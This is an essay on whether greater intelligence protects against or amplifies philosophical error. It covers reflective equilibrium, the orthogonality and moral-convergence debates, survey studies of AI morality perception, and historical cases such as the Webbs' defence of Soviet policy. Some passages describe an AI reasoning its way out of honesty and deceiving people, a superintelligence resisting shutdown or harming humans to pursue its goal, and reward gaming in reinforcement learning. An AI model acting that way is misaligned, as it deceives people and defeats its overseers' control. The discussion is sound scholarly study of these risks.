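# Whether greater intelligence protects against philosophical error or amplifies it

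## What the question asks and why it is hard to test

Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether greater intelligence protects against philosophical error. Intelligence here means the general ability to solve problems and reach goals. Psychologists measure it with cognitive tests, and AI researchers measure it by a machine's performance across tasks. Judgment is the narrower ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones and give each consideration its proper weight. A philosophical error is a mistaken conclusion about a question that observation or proof cannot settle, such as what is right or how to act under uncertainty.

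Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants, use the word "mistaken" in its ordinary sense. People who reject moral realism can use it for a conclusion that someone would give up with better information or more thought.

### Two expectations and a third possibility

The *protection hypothesis* is that greater intelligence makes philosophical error less likely or less severe. A better reasoner notices more contradictions, thinks of more objections, keeps more facts in mind and falls for fewer fallacies. These abilities reduce error in mathematics and the sciences, and it would be odd if they stopped working in ethics. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, adds an argument from evolution. Natural selection produced a general faculty of reason without ever rewarding correct philosophical views, and people used that faculty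 to work out, for example, that logical positivism (the doctrine that only verifiable claims have meaning) is false. A machine with far more general intelligence might similarly be good at philosophy without anyone aiming for it. Bentham's Bulldog regards this as possible but not obvious.

The *amplification hypothesis* is the claim that greater intelligence makes philosophical error more likely, more severe or harder to correct. In *Smart People Believe Weird Things*, Michael Shermer (2002) argued that smart people believe strange things because they "are skilled at defending beliefs they arrived at for non-smart reasons". On this view, people get their beliefs from upbringing, temperament and friends, then use their intelligence to collect support for them and explain away the contrary evidence. Gifted reasoners can also follow a long argument further than other people can, which takes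 them further from the truth if one of its premises is bad.

Those last three effects can occur separately. Shermer's position supports only the claim that errors become harder to correct. In *Why People Believe Weird Things*, he found mixed evidence on whether clever people hold fewer strange beliefs. A 1974 study of high-school seniors in Georgia linked higher IQ to less superstition, but New Age ideas later spread among educated and intelligent people. He concluded that intelligence is mostly independent of belief. His evidence that clever people defend their errors better is weaker, since much of it comes from his own dealings with the people whose claims he investigated.

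A third possibility is that intelligence makes no difference by itself. Its effect would depend on what the reasoner wants to conclude, on whether anything corrects a wrong answer, and on where the reasoning starts. Some psychological findings fit this possibility better than they fit either hypothesis. Stanovich, West and Toplak (*Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, 2013) reviewed research on myside bias, the habit of evaluating evidence in a way that favours one's prior opinions, and found that its size has very little relation to intelligence. However, Burgoyne et al. (*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, 2021) note that scores on tests of rational thinking do rise with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through novel problems.

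One experiment in their review shows how the two findings fit together. The researchers told one group of American students that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. Another group read the same statistics about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and were asked whether Germany should ban it. In the first group 78.4% favoured a ban, compared with 51.4% in the second. Students above the median in cognitive ability showed the bias as strongly as those below it. No student saw both versions, so nothing in the task hinted that nationality was the issue. More able people do better when experimenters give a warning, for instance by telling participants to judge whether a conclusion follows and ignore whether they believe it. The British Psychological Society's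 *What intelligence tests miss* extends the pattern to framing effects, anchoring and several other classic biases, which are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version.

So ability helped people who knew there was a bias to correct. The samples were mostly university students, which narrows the range of ability and can hide a relationship. A preference for domestically made cars is also quite different from a theory of ethics. Still, the results count against a simple form of either hypothesis, because the abler students were about as biased as the others.

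### Four kinds of error

"Philosophical error" covers several kinds of failure, and intelligence is more likely to prevent some than others. Suppose someone concludes that there is nothing wrong with commercial fishing.

The conclusion may rest on an *invalid step*. The argument "Practices that cause needless pain are wrong; fishing causes no needless pain; so fishing is not wrong" sounds reasonable but is invalid, because fishing could be wrong for some other reason. Raw reasoning ability is well suited to finding such mistakes, since anyone can check the argument's form without taking a view on fishing.

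A *false premise* is a different fault. A person may reason flawlessly from the belief that fish cannot feel pain. Intelligence helps if evidence exists and the person looks for it, and it can expose a premise that conflicts with their other beliefs, but it cannot supply missing data. A more intelligent person will also draw more false conclusions from a false premise, and do so faster.

A *wrong weighting of considerations* is an error of judgment more than of intelligence, and it can occur even when every premise is true. Someone might accept that fish suffer and that fishing communities need an income, but give one of these far too much weight against the other. A capable reasoner can keep more considerations in view and notice when the weights shift from case to case. But no calculation can determine how much weight a livelihood should have against a given amount of animal pain, and a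 person who applies the wrong weights consistently does not contradict themselves.

Last, the person may have a *bad starting intuition*, for example that animal suffering does not matter at all. Reasoning can dislodge an intuition by showing that it conflicts with others the person holds more firmly. This fails if the person's other beliefs agree with the intuition, or if the person is willing to give up any that don't.

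The hypothesis that intelligence protects against philosophical error is therefore most plausible for invalid steps in reasoning and least plausible for starting intuitions. But philosophical disputes between competent people seldom depend on an obvious fallacy.

### Why philosophy gives weak feedback

Ethical conclusions are hard to test because people can compare them only with other judgments, their own or somebody else's. By contrast, an engineer who miscalculates loads finds out when the bridge falls down, and even someone who dislikes a theorem can check its proof line by line. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, distinguishes this problem from the difficulty of forecasting or of predicting whether a new technology is safe. Evidence in those fields arrives slowly, but researchers can practise on shorter forecasts or lower-stakes cases and grade the results.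 They can never get that kind of empirical feedback on ethical conclusions. Carlsmith allows that one can observe where consensus forms, but this doesn't establish whether the consensus is right.

Consequences do provide some correction. If a government adopts a policy because it expects the policy to end hunger, and hunger grows, the outcome shows that this factual premise was wrong, but not how much liberty would have been worth giving up for food.

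People can know things even when feedback is weak. Bentham's Bulldog points out that we know many things nobody can verify, such as that stars beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist, or that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that unverifiable questions have no answers, but it helps less in deciding who has found those answers, because almost everyone already accepts these examples. Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what probability a person should assign to a coin having landed heads when she is woken, is more contested. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that the answer is one third, but concedes that others disagree about which philosophical claims count as known.

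Weak feedback also matters for the amplification hypothesis. Even a brilliant defence of a bad bridge design fails once the bridge opens to traffic, but a philosopher can go on defending a bad moral theory for as long as they find replies to objections, and intelligence makes replies easier to find.

### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers mostly rely on reflective equilibrium in place of external tests. The American philosopher John Rawls named the method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as dominant in moral and political philosophy. The reasoner begins with considered judgments, which are those made while well informed, calm and with nothing personal to gain, and then looks for general principles that might account for them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, the reasoner revises one of them, and continues until they fit,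 a state also called reflective equilibrium. In the narrow form, the reasoner only tidies up the initial judgments. In the wide form, which Rawls endorsed, the reasoner also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and may change any judgment.

Most philosophers treat reflective equilibrium as provisional, since a new argument can upset it. Many writers about AI instead use the phrase to mean a final, stable state that a mind would reach after considering every possible moral argument, as a commenter on the forum LessWrong noted in *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*.

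Two people can follow the method without a slip and finish in disagreement. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example that needs only four sentences. Someone starts with three judgments:

- A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- A bystander may switch a runaway trolley to another track, so that it kills one workman and not five.
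- A bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five.

The person then considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. The principle fits the verdicts on the judge and the bridge, but it forbids using the switch. One reasoner accepts the principle and decides that the bystander must leave the switch alone. Another keeps the verdict about the switch and rejects the principle. Both now have consistent beliefs, but they disagree about whether the five workmen may be saved.

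Greater intelligence would not obviously settle conflicts between principles and intuitions, because the method of reflective equilibrium leaves open how to resolve them. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) list four possible responses: ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or change how strictly cases must match it. They imagine Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who start from the same place and consider the same cases until they reach such a conflict. One then overrides his intuition and the other amends his principle, yet both have applied the method correctly. In the paper's computer simulations, reasoners left to themselves tend to drift apart, and some still diverge when they share intuitions, starting rules and strategies for handling conflict.

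Freivogel's own simulations are more encouraging about agreement. His model scores each combination of commitments *C* and theory *T*, given the initial commitments *C*₀, by a weighted sum:

*Z* = 0.55 × *A*(*C*, *T*) + 0.35 × *S*(*T*) + 0.10 × *F*(*C* | *C*₀)

*A* measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, *S* measures how much the theory covers with how few principles, and *F* measures how close the commitments stay to the initial ones. The program adjusts theory and commitments in turn until the score stops improving. In the trolley example, it adopts the principle and gives up the verdict about the switch. Freivogel ran it on thousands of randomly generated sets of arguments, each with two different starting points. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs, about a quarter, the two equilibria were the same. Full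 agreement was uncommon, but the share of pairs whose positions could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% before the process to 31% after it.

### Coherent or correct

Such a process makes a person's beliefs fit together. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore presents reflective equilibrium as an account of justification rather than truth. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that nobody has given a reason to think that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief indicates how credible the belief is, so the process could produce a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath developed this objection by imagining a person whose considered judgment is that killing at random is morally required. On the standard account, that judgment enters the process like any other, and a sufficiently stubborn person could build a consistent morality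 around it.

Defenders reply that critics focus on the convictions a person starts with and neglect the process of revising them. Most people with a vile conviction also hold others that conflict with it, and a wide search for arguments may lead them to give up the vile one. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, add that critics overlook the social side of the method. A survey chapter titled *Reflective Equilibrium* concedes that there are serious objections to coherence as a source of justification, but argues that the method is still the best feasible way to reach moral understanding and to justify one's judgments to others.

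These replies give good reason to use the method, since someone who has never examined their views is hardly better placed to find the truth. But they do not show that using the method more skillfully brings a reasoner with bad starting points closer to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog, whose essay is otherwise optimistic, admits that reasoning might only make a person's views more coherent and leave the wrong starting points in place.

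Agreement does not guarantee correctness either. Freivogel's randomly generated sentences had no content, so there was no moral truth for the simulated reasoners to discover. Their positions still became more compatible, he suspects because they shared a preference for simple theories of wide scope. In further runs, he tried every possible starting point in 30 argument structures. Hundreds of starting points typically led to about 22 end states, yet in every structure, each sentence appeared in some end state and its negation in another. If intelligent people or machines come to agree on an ethical theory, it may be because they have found the truth or because they share a taste in theories.

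### Why it matters for AI

AI developers train their systems towards values such as honesty, and those systems will have to apply these values in situations nobody foresaw, which Carlsmith considers a large part of philosophy. Such reflection can improve a value. A person who once thought eating meat was fine may think it through and decide it is wrong, and a machine might similarly correct a blind spot of its makers. But reflection can also dissolve a value, as in Carlsmith's example of an AI that begins with a commitment to honesty, concludes on reflection that honesty is misguided or outweighed, and starts to deceive people.

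The two cases look alike from the outside, because in both a system departs from what its developers taught it and has an argument for doing so that they may be unable to fault. If the protection hypothesis is true, the developers have some reason to defer to the more intelligent party, but if the amplification hypothesis is true, the quality of the argument should reassure them much less. And if the orthogonality thesis is right that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, the developers can learn little from the system's ability about which case they are looking at.

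### What counts as evidence

Examples for either side are easy to find, and much depends on which ability was measured. An IQ score, a doctorate, fame in physics and the size of a language model are all stand-ins for intelligence, but they are not interchangeable. Shermer relied on degrees, university posts and publications, which also reflect training and ambition. A study may also measure skill at producing arguments but not skill at judging them.

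Studies also differ in what they count as an error. The experiment with the two cars counted it as an error to treat equal dangers differently, so it needed no theory of when a government should ban a vehicle. But because tests of consistency don't check answers against such a theory, they cannot detect a mistake that a person makes consistently. Other studies count disagreement with experts or with most people as an error, which would make every moral reformer who was ahead of the times wrong.

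Any test also depends on who judges the answers. Experts are the natural choice, but *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) reports persistent scepticism about relying on expert testimony to settle philosophical questions, along with a common worry that philosophers' lack of consensus shows a lack of progress. The two hypotheses also apply to the judges themselves. A panel of exceptionally intelligent philosophers is the best one available if intelligence protects against error, but it may be unusually good at defending a wrong verdict if intelligence amplifies error.

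## The argument that a superintelligence would discover morality

A panel of exceptionally intelligent philosophers might still agree on a wrong verdict, but many people expect that a far greater intelligence would not. This is the protection hypothesis at its most ambitious. It concerns superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. A post on LessWrong, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, sets out the reasoning in numbered steps, which come down to these:

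1. There are moral truths.
2. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs.
3. So more intelligent agents tend to have more true moral beliefs.
4. Believing that an act is wrong is a strong motive not to do it.
5. So a superintelligence would probably have morally good goals and act on them.

Each step of the argument describes a tendency, and one commenter objected that tendencies of unknown strength do not justify saying "probably". A machine might be intelligent enough to overpower humanity but still well below the level at which these tendencies become reliable.

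### Why the argument appeals to philosophers

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on cannot choose how far it takes them. His account begins with small groups whose members have to justify their conduct to one another. "It benefits me" persuades nobody else, so a person who wants support must offer a reason that others could accept. People who get used to giving such reasons may notice that favouring their own group is as hard to justify as favouring themselves, and that from an impartial point of view their own interests count for no more than a stranger's.

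The reasoners in Singer's argument want their conduct to be justifiable, and they live among rough equals whose agreement they need. A superintelligence might not need anyone's agreement, and it could understand every step of the argument without wanting to justify its conduct.

In *On What Matters* (2011), the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit argued that three moral traditions, suitably improved, support the same principles. Kantians look for principles that everyone could will to be universal, contractualists for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists for principles whose general acceptance would have the best results. Parfit thought they had been climbing the same mountain on different sides. Susan Wolf, in a commentary printed with the book, doubted that the traditions need to converge on a single principle. Even if Parfit was right, the theories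 he reconciled already assume that every person matters, so his result is little evidence of what a reasoner without that assumption would conclude.

There is also some evidence from psychology and history. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, a 2024 paper by Dung that rejects the convergence argument, discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and proposes that people learn to respond to a situation's moral and non-moral features together, with each ability depending on the other. If machines learn in a similar way, a highly capable one would normally acquire moral sensitivity, and engineers could not easily remove it without damaging its other abilities. In a shorter summary of the paper, Dung also reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis and that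 most left Germany and Austria. Many of those who left were Jewish and had lost their posts, which weakens this evidence.

### Whether intelligence leads to moral truth

The first premise has respectable support. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is and how anyone could know about it) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, against 26% for anti-realism.

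The step from true beliefs in general to true moral beliefs is harder to justify. Realists often compare ethics with mathematics. People worked out by reasoning, not observation, that there is no largest prime number, and a superintelligence would surely know it. But the claim that there is a largest prime leads to a contradiction, whereas a false moral view may be consistent, as critics of reflective equilibrium point out.

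Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gave a reason to doubt that human moral reasoning leads to the independent moral truths that realists believe in. Natural selection strongly influenced what people value. Most of us think that we should protect our children and return favours, and ancestors who thought so left more descendants. Street asked how this process relates to those truths.

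Realists can answer that evolution's influence on moral judgments has no relation to moral truth, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had pushed people towards the truth. Or they can answer that evolution favoured ancestors who perceived moral truths. That is a scientific hypothesis, and a simpler one is that people who value their children have more surviving grandchildren, whether or not children are in fact valuable. Careful reflection does not obviously help, because people test their moral judgments against other moral judgments that evolution also shaped.

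The philosopher David Enoch replied in 2010 that evolution could have led people roughly to the moral truth without selecting values because they were true. If survival is at least somewhat good, then the values that evolution favoured because they promote survival are approximately correct. Street answers that such replies beg the question, since they assume one moral truth in order to show that people can find moral truths. Enoch's reply would also give little reason to think that a machine's values are correct, because they would not come from a long history of selection for survival.

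In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but not the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own. Natural selection should have worked against that belief, so people more probably reached it by reasoning. Any intelligent being, including a machine, could reason the same way. But religion, culture and the advantages of a reputation for fairness might also explain the belief. Even if it did not come from evolution, that would remove one reason to doubt it without showing that it is true.

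If a superintelligence discovered the moral truth, humans might not welcome the result. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that agents should maximise pleasure minus suffering. A superintelligence that acted on this view would have strong reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient at this, so everyone would die. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximise pleasure.

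### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. On this view, which he called the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not bring good goals with it. A machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold very complex goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

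Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and much of the orthogonality thesis's plausibility comes from this definition. David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act supports the thesis, but the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, the thesis could still hold, because a machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or might be highly intelligent without acquiring them.

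Bostrom illustrates the difference between intelligence and rationality with a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, but claims that such a man could be an excellent planner.

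Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for this narrow kind of intelligence but deny that it supports the usual warnings about superintelligence. Those warnings concern a machine that humans could not control, which they think would need more of the general intelligence that humans have. Someone with general intelligence can reconsider what they are doing. An adult playing chess with a child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves and let the child win, or may stop playing to do something more important. People also reconsider goals on ethical grounds, and a superintelligence should be able to do anything people can.

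Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who warn about superintelligence suppose that such a machine could realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they do not suppose that it would realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the first kind of realisation and not the second. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument that a superintelligence would threaten human existence, though they do not conclude that it would be good. They add that a narrower but very capable planner could still do great damage.

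Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought differs from being able to accept it. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins", the claim that some things matter more than winning at Go is also false, and a superintelligent Go player would reject it. If the phrase instead means something independent of the machine's goals, such as "involves fewer violations of the Ten Commandments", the machine could accept the claim and carry on as before, because it does not care about the Ten Commandments.

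He applies the same reasoning to changes of goal. A machine considering whether to switch its goal from making paperclips to preserving ecosystems can compare the two only by the standard of its present goal. It will therefore choose whichever would lead to more paperclips, which will nearly always mean keeping the goal it has. One exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopted the ecosystem goal, and promised it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others would trade with it.

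Häggström acknowledges that this reply assumes a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal by which it judges everything else, which is one of the things defenders of convergence deny. Human beings seem to support their view, since people do change what they live for. Häggström suggests that people do this because they are confused about what their final goals are, if they have any. Dung suggests that a human being's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. But this does not seem to explain a hunger striker who starves for a cause.

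### Armstrong's defence

Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends the orthogonality thesis by working out what its opponents must believe. If there is some goal *G* that no highly intelligent agent could have, then a society that badly wanted to build a highly intelligent agent with that goal would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. No system of rewards or evolutionary pressure could produce one.

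Armstrong also imagined an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions about the world. Engineers could connect it to a machine of human intelligence with goal *G*. This machine would generate possible actions, ask the oracle what each would lead to, and pick the one that best served *G*. Together they would form a superintelligence with goal *G*. So anyone who thinks such a superintelligence is impossible must also think that nobody could build an oracle.

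Designers usually want their machines to keep the goals they were given, which raises a further difficulty for the view that superintelligences would converge on a small set of goals. If designers expected an unwanted drift towards morality, they would try to prevent it, and the convergence view implies that they would almost always fail.

These arguments make it very plausible that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist. They are weaker evidence about what developers will probably build. The LessWrong post concedes that such an agent may exist among all possible designs, and disputes only the claim that high intelligence barely constrains goals.

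A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested one way convergence might happen. A machine might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond some point, and that ability might also lead it to give up arbitrary goals. This resembles the claim that philosophical skill comes with superintelligence by default. Armstrong answered that nobody understands philosophical ability well enough to call this likely. The commenter thought that nobody understands it well enough to call it very unlikely either, which seems right.

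Dung looks at how developers train current AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximise a reward its designers specify, and it can become excellent at maximising almost any reward, however pointless. For example, agents in video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely. This suggests that abilities and goals can be independent in machines even if they are connected in people. Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train the very broad abilities of a superintelligence, and whether the point holds for systems trained in other ways.

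### Whether moral beliefs motivate

The fourth premise of the convergence argument relies on moral internalism, the view that moral judgments are necessarily connected to motivation. The strong form is that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. Many internalists accept only a conditional form, in which the connection holds if a person is, for instance, psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither in the relevant sense, so the argument works only if the strong form, or something close to it, is true.

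In the PhilPapers survey, 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% rejected it or leaned against it. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer philosophers accept both premises than one would expect from the separate figures.

Dung first answers that the convergence argument misreads the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers ever and have no interest in acting on them. In Dung's example, someone whose only goal is for their football team to win has a reason not to let that goal change, because if it did, they might end up playing for the other side. They would still have that reason even if they knew everything about the other team's merits.

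Dung's second answer grants strong internalism but denies that it helps. Philosophers discuss amoralists, people who understand morality well in theory and are completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists accept that a professor of ethics could be like this, but they say that when such a person calls something wrong, they are not making a genuine moral judgment. They are using the word without fully meaning it, or reporting what other people call wrong. Dung applies this to a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns all humans into paperclips. Internalism allows for this and implies only that the machine's moral judgment was not sincere.

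Defenders of convergence might reply that a machine without genuine moral judgments lacks some true beliefs, and so is less intelligent than the argument supposes. But this moves the difficulty from the fourth premise to the third. If genuine moral belief includes motivation, intelligence alone may not be enough to produce it, because it could also require concern for others. If it doesn't include motivation, a machine could have every true moral belief and ignore them all.

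The LessWrong post also offers a weaker version of the premise, in which believing that an act is wrong gives a sufficiently rational agent some motivation not to do it, though other motives can outweigh this one. This version is easier to believe, but a weak moral motivation would not stop a machine with a much stronger desire to make paperclips.

The argument needs several contested claims to be true at once. Häggström lists three: that there is an objective morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and that any such agent who knows it must act on it. He is sceptical of the combination, which he calls a tall order, but would not put its probability at zero. A person who gave each claim a 70% chance, and thought them independent, would give all three about a 34% chance.

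### If there are no moral truths

If moral realism is false, a superintelligence has no moral truths to discover, and better reasoning could only work with the values it already has. Street draws the same conclusion about people, since she thinks what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values and the facts. In a 2009 paper, she argued that a being like Parfit's man who does not care about future Tuesdays would be very strange but need not be making a mistake.

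Reasoners with similar starting points could still agree. Humans share an evolutionary history, and nearly all dislike pain and care about some other people. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that morality is what belonging to a social species feels like, and that it would be different if people were more like lions or naked mole rats. A machine would lack these attitudes unless its makers supplied them. Language models that learned from similar human writing might agree with one another for that reason alone.

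Similar starting points may not be enough for people to reach the same moral conclusions. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* argues that ethics has many "free parameters", details that a general theory leaves open. Two people who agree that only pleasure matters may still disagree about which kind of experience is best. If no moral fact settles the question, there is little reason to expect different methods of reflection to give the same answer. Forethought's related paper *Convergence and Compromise* treats wide agreement on the correct morality as only one route to a very good future, and also considers partial agreement combined with trade between people who hold different values.

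Häggström, drawing on comments by Armstrong, pictures a machine's goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the machine reflects. Every path ends at the true morality if the convergence argument is right, while a path could end at almost any point if the orthogonality thesis is right. There could also be a moderate number of end points, each attracting the paths that begin near it, or no end points, so that goals keep changing forever. Freivogel's simulated reasoners fit the case with a moderate number of end points. In that case, developers would have to find out which end points are good and make sure that a machine starts close enough to one of them.

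### People infer morality from intelligence

Many people who have never heard the convergence argument already expect its conclusion. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. They report 3,895 participants in total, although the sample sizes they list for each study add up to 3,913. The table shows how a description of greater intelligence affected judgments of morality.

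| Study | Participants | What they read | Effect on perceived morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 331 | Optimistic or pessimistic expert views of future AI | Higher |
| Pilot B | 374 | An AI of high or low intelligence, shown by vaccine research | Higher |
| Pilot C | 362 | A language model before and after a breakthrough | Higher |
| Pilot D | 332 | An autonomous agent before and after a breakthrough | Higher |
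| 1a | 695 | A human or AI of high or low intelligence | ηp² = 0.11 |
| 1b | 739 | A human or AI before and after a breakthrough | Up 0.22 points for the human; 0.89 points more for the AI |
| 2a | 353 | A human or AI good or bad at achieving goals | Competence ηp² = 0.50; motivation ηp² = 0.16 |
| 2b | 362 | The same, before and after a breakthrough | Motivation *d* = 1.07 for the AI, 0.56 for the human |
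| 3 | 365 | The same, with participants rating the change itself | Competence *d* = 1.25 for both; motivation *d* = 0.92 for the AI, 0.89 for the human |

Partial eta squared (ηp²) is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after the other factors' effects are removed. Cohen's *d* measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. Participants in the five main studies rated either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, who in some versions took a pill that made him superhumanly intelligent. Studies 1a and 1b also included versions that changed the agent's morality but not its intelligence, and participants rated the more moral agent as more intelligent.

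Studies 2a, 2b and 3 are most relevant to the convergence argument because they separate moral competence from moral motivation. Competence meant knowing moral norms, predicting which actions would have good or bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right. Motivation meant wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. Myers and Everett told participants to define intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had, which is close to Bostrom's definition. Participants expected greater intelligence to improve both competence and motivation, but competence more.

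Dung warns against this inference from ability to good motives, and in study 2b people made it more readily about the AI (OmegaAI) than about the man (Tom). The increase in intelligence also made OmegaAI seem much more trustworthy (*d* = 1.05) but had no clear effect on trust in Tom. In study 3, participants expected greater intelligence to make the AI both more trustworthy (*d* = 0.78) and more dangerous (*d* = 0.46), so they did not simply assume that an intelligent machine is safe.

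The participants in the main studies were British adults recruited online, who judged brief descriptions of imaginary agents. They knew almost nothing about OmegaAI except that it was very intelligent, so they had little else to go on when asked how fair it was. They might not infer fairness from intelligence when judging a real system. The studies also cannot show that this inference is mistaken. Myers and Everett point out that the more capable AI systems now in use do tend to match human moral intuitions better. They attribute this largely to developers' efforts in safety training, so people who trust a more intelligent system may be right for a reason that would not apply to one released without that training.

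## Great minds and terrible or crank conclusions: the Webbs, Heidegger, Fisher and Pauling

Some intelligent people of the past reached conclusions that almost everyone now finds terrible or foolish, and historians know far more about these people than Myers and Everett's participants knew about OmegaAI. Sidney and Beatrice Webb praised Stalin's Soviet Union, Martin Heidegger supported the Nazis, R. A. Fisher campaigned for eugenics, and Linus Pauling claimed that large doses of vitamin C prolonged the lives of cancer patients. Observation could settle parts of these questions, so not all of the errors were strictly philosophical. That makes them easier to study, because we can check what evidence each person had and how they responded to it.

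### The Webbs and the Soviet famine

The Webbs were British social researchers who helped found the London School of Economics and spent decades studying trade unions, local government and the Poor Law. They were members of the Fabian Society, which sought to achieve socialism through gradual reform. They visited the Soviet Union in 1932 and 1934, when both were over seventy, and described its institutions at great length in *Soviet Communism* (Webb and Webb, 1936).

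The Webbs made their clearest case for the new system in the book's epilogue, also published as a pamphlet, *Is Soviet Communism a New Civilisation?* (1936). They argued that capitalists produce whatever brings a profit, which causes booms, slumps and mass unemployment. In the Soviet Union, by their account, a planning commission collected returns from every factory, mine and farm, compared them with what the population needed, and gave each enterprise its share of the work. No owner took a profit, so everybody's income depended on total output, and each worker gained when any other worker did better. The Webbs inferred that conflicts of interest in production had disappeared. This follows only if the planners know what people need and the public can correct them when they are wrong.

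Millions of Soviet peasants starved in the early 1930s after the state forced them into collective farms and took much of their grain. Krasavchenko (2021), in *British Requiem for the Peasantry in the USSR*, describes how two British journalists drew attention to this man-made famine. Muggeridge (1933), in *The Soviet and the Peasantry*, reported that conditions along the Volga were as bad as in the North Caucasus and Ukraine, which he had just visited. Two days later, the Manchester Guardian's *Famine in Russia* (1933) carried the account of Gareth Jones, who spoke Russian and had walked through Ukraine. Jones compared the famine to that of 1921, when millions died.

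The Webbs knew of such reports and wrote an elaborate reply. They argued that some crops fail every year in so large a country, and that the shortage was patchy, with one collective farm having an excellent harvest while its neighbour, under the same weather, was in distress. A Ukrainian nationalist leader boasted that resistance had left whole tracts unsown, and his Soviet enemies gave a similar account when they complained of sabotage. The Webbs concluded that the peasants had caused the shortage by refusing to sow and reap, and they called it a general strike rather than a famine.

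Much of this is competent reasoning. Historians give extra weight to a point on which hostile witnesses agree. But people can starve no matter who causes a shortage, and in the last step the Webbs replaced a question about deaths with one about blame. A few pages later, they also reported that officials had repeatedly gone back to successful farms to take more grain, which suggests a simpler reason why peasants stopped growing it.

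In one case, the Webbs' expertise seems to have made their judgment worse. The Soviet government was deporting families who had no food to work on railways, canals and mines. The Webbs compared this to the English Poor Law, which from 1834 gave relief to able-bodied paupers only if they entered a workhouse. They wrote that the Soviet state had no workhouses, so it sent hungry people to places with work. They admitted that innocent people suffered, but thought the government could hardly have acted otherwise. Someone who knew less about the Poor Law would have been less likely to see deportation as relief.

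They used similar reasoning to deny that Stalin was a dictator, but their three points are all compatible with dictatorship. They pointed out that no law gave him authority over other citizens and that he had told an interviewer that decisions by one person are nearly always one-sided. They also argued that Soviet policy had changed course so often that he must have been an inefficient dictator if he was one at all.

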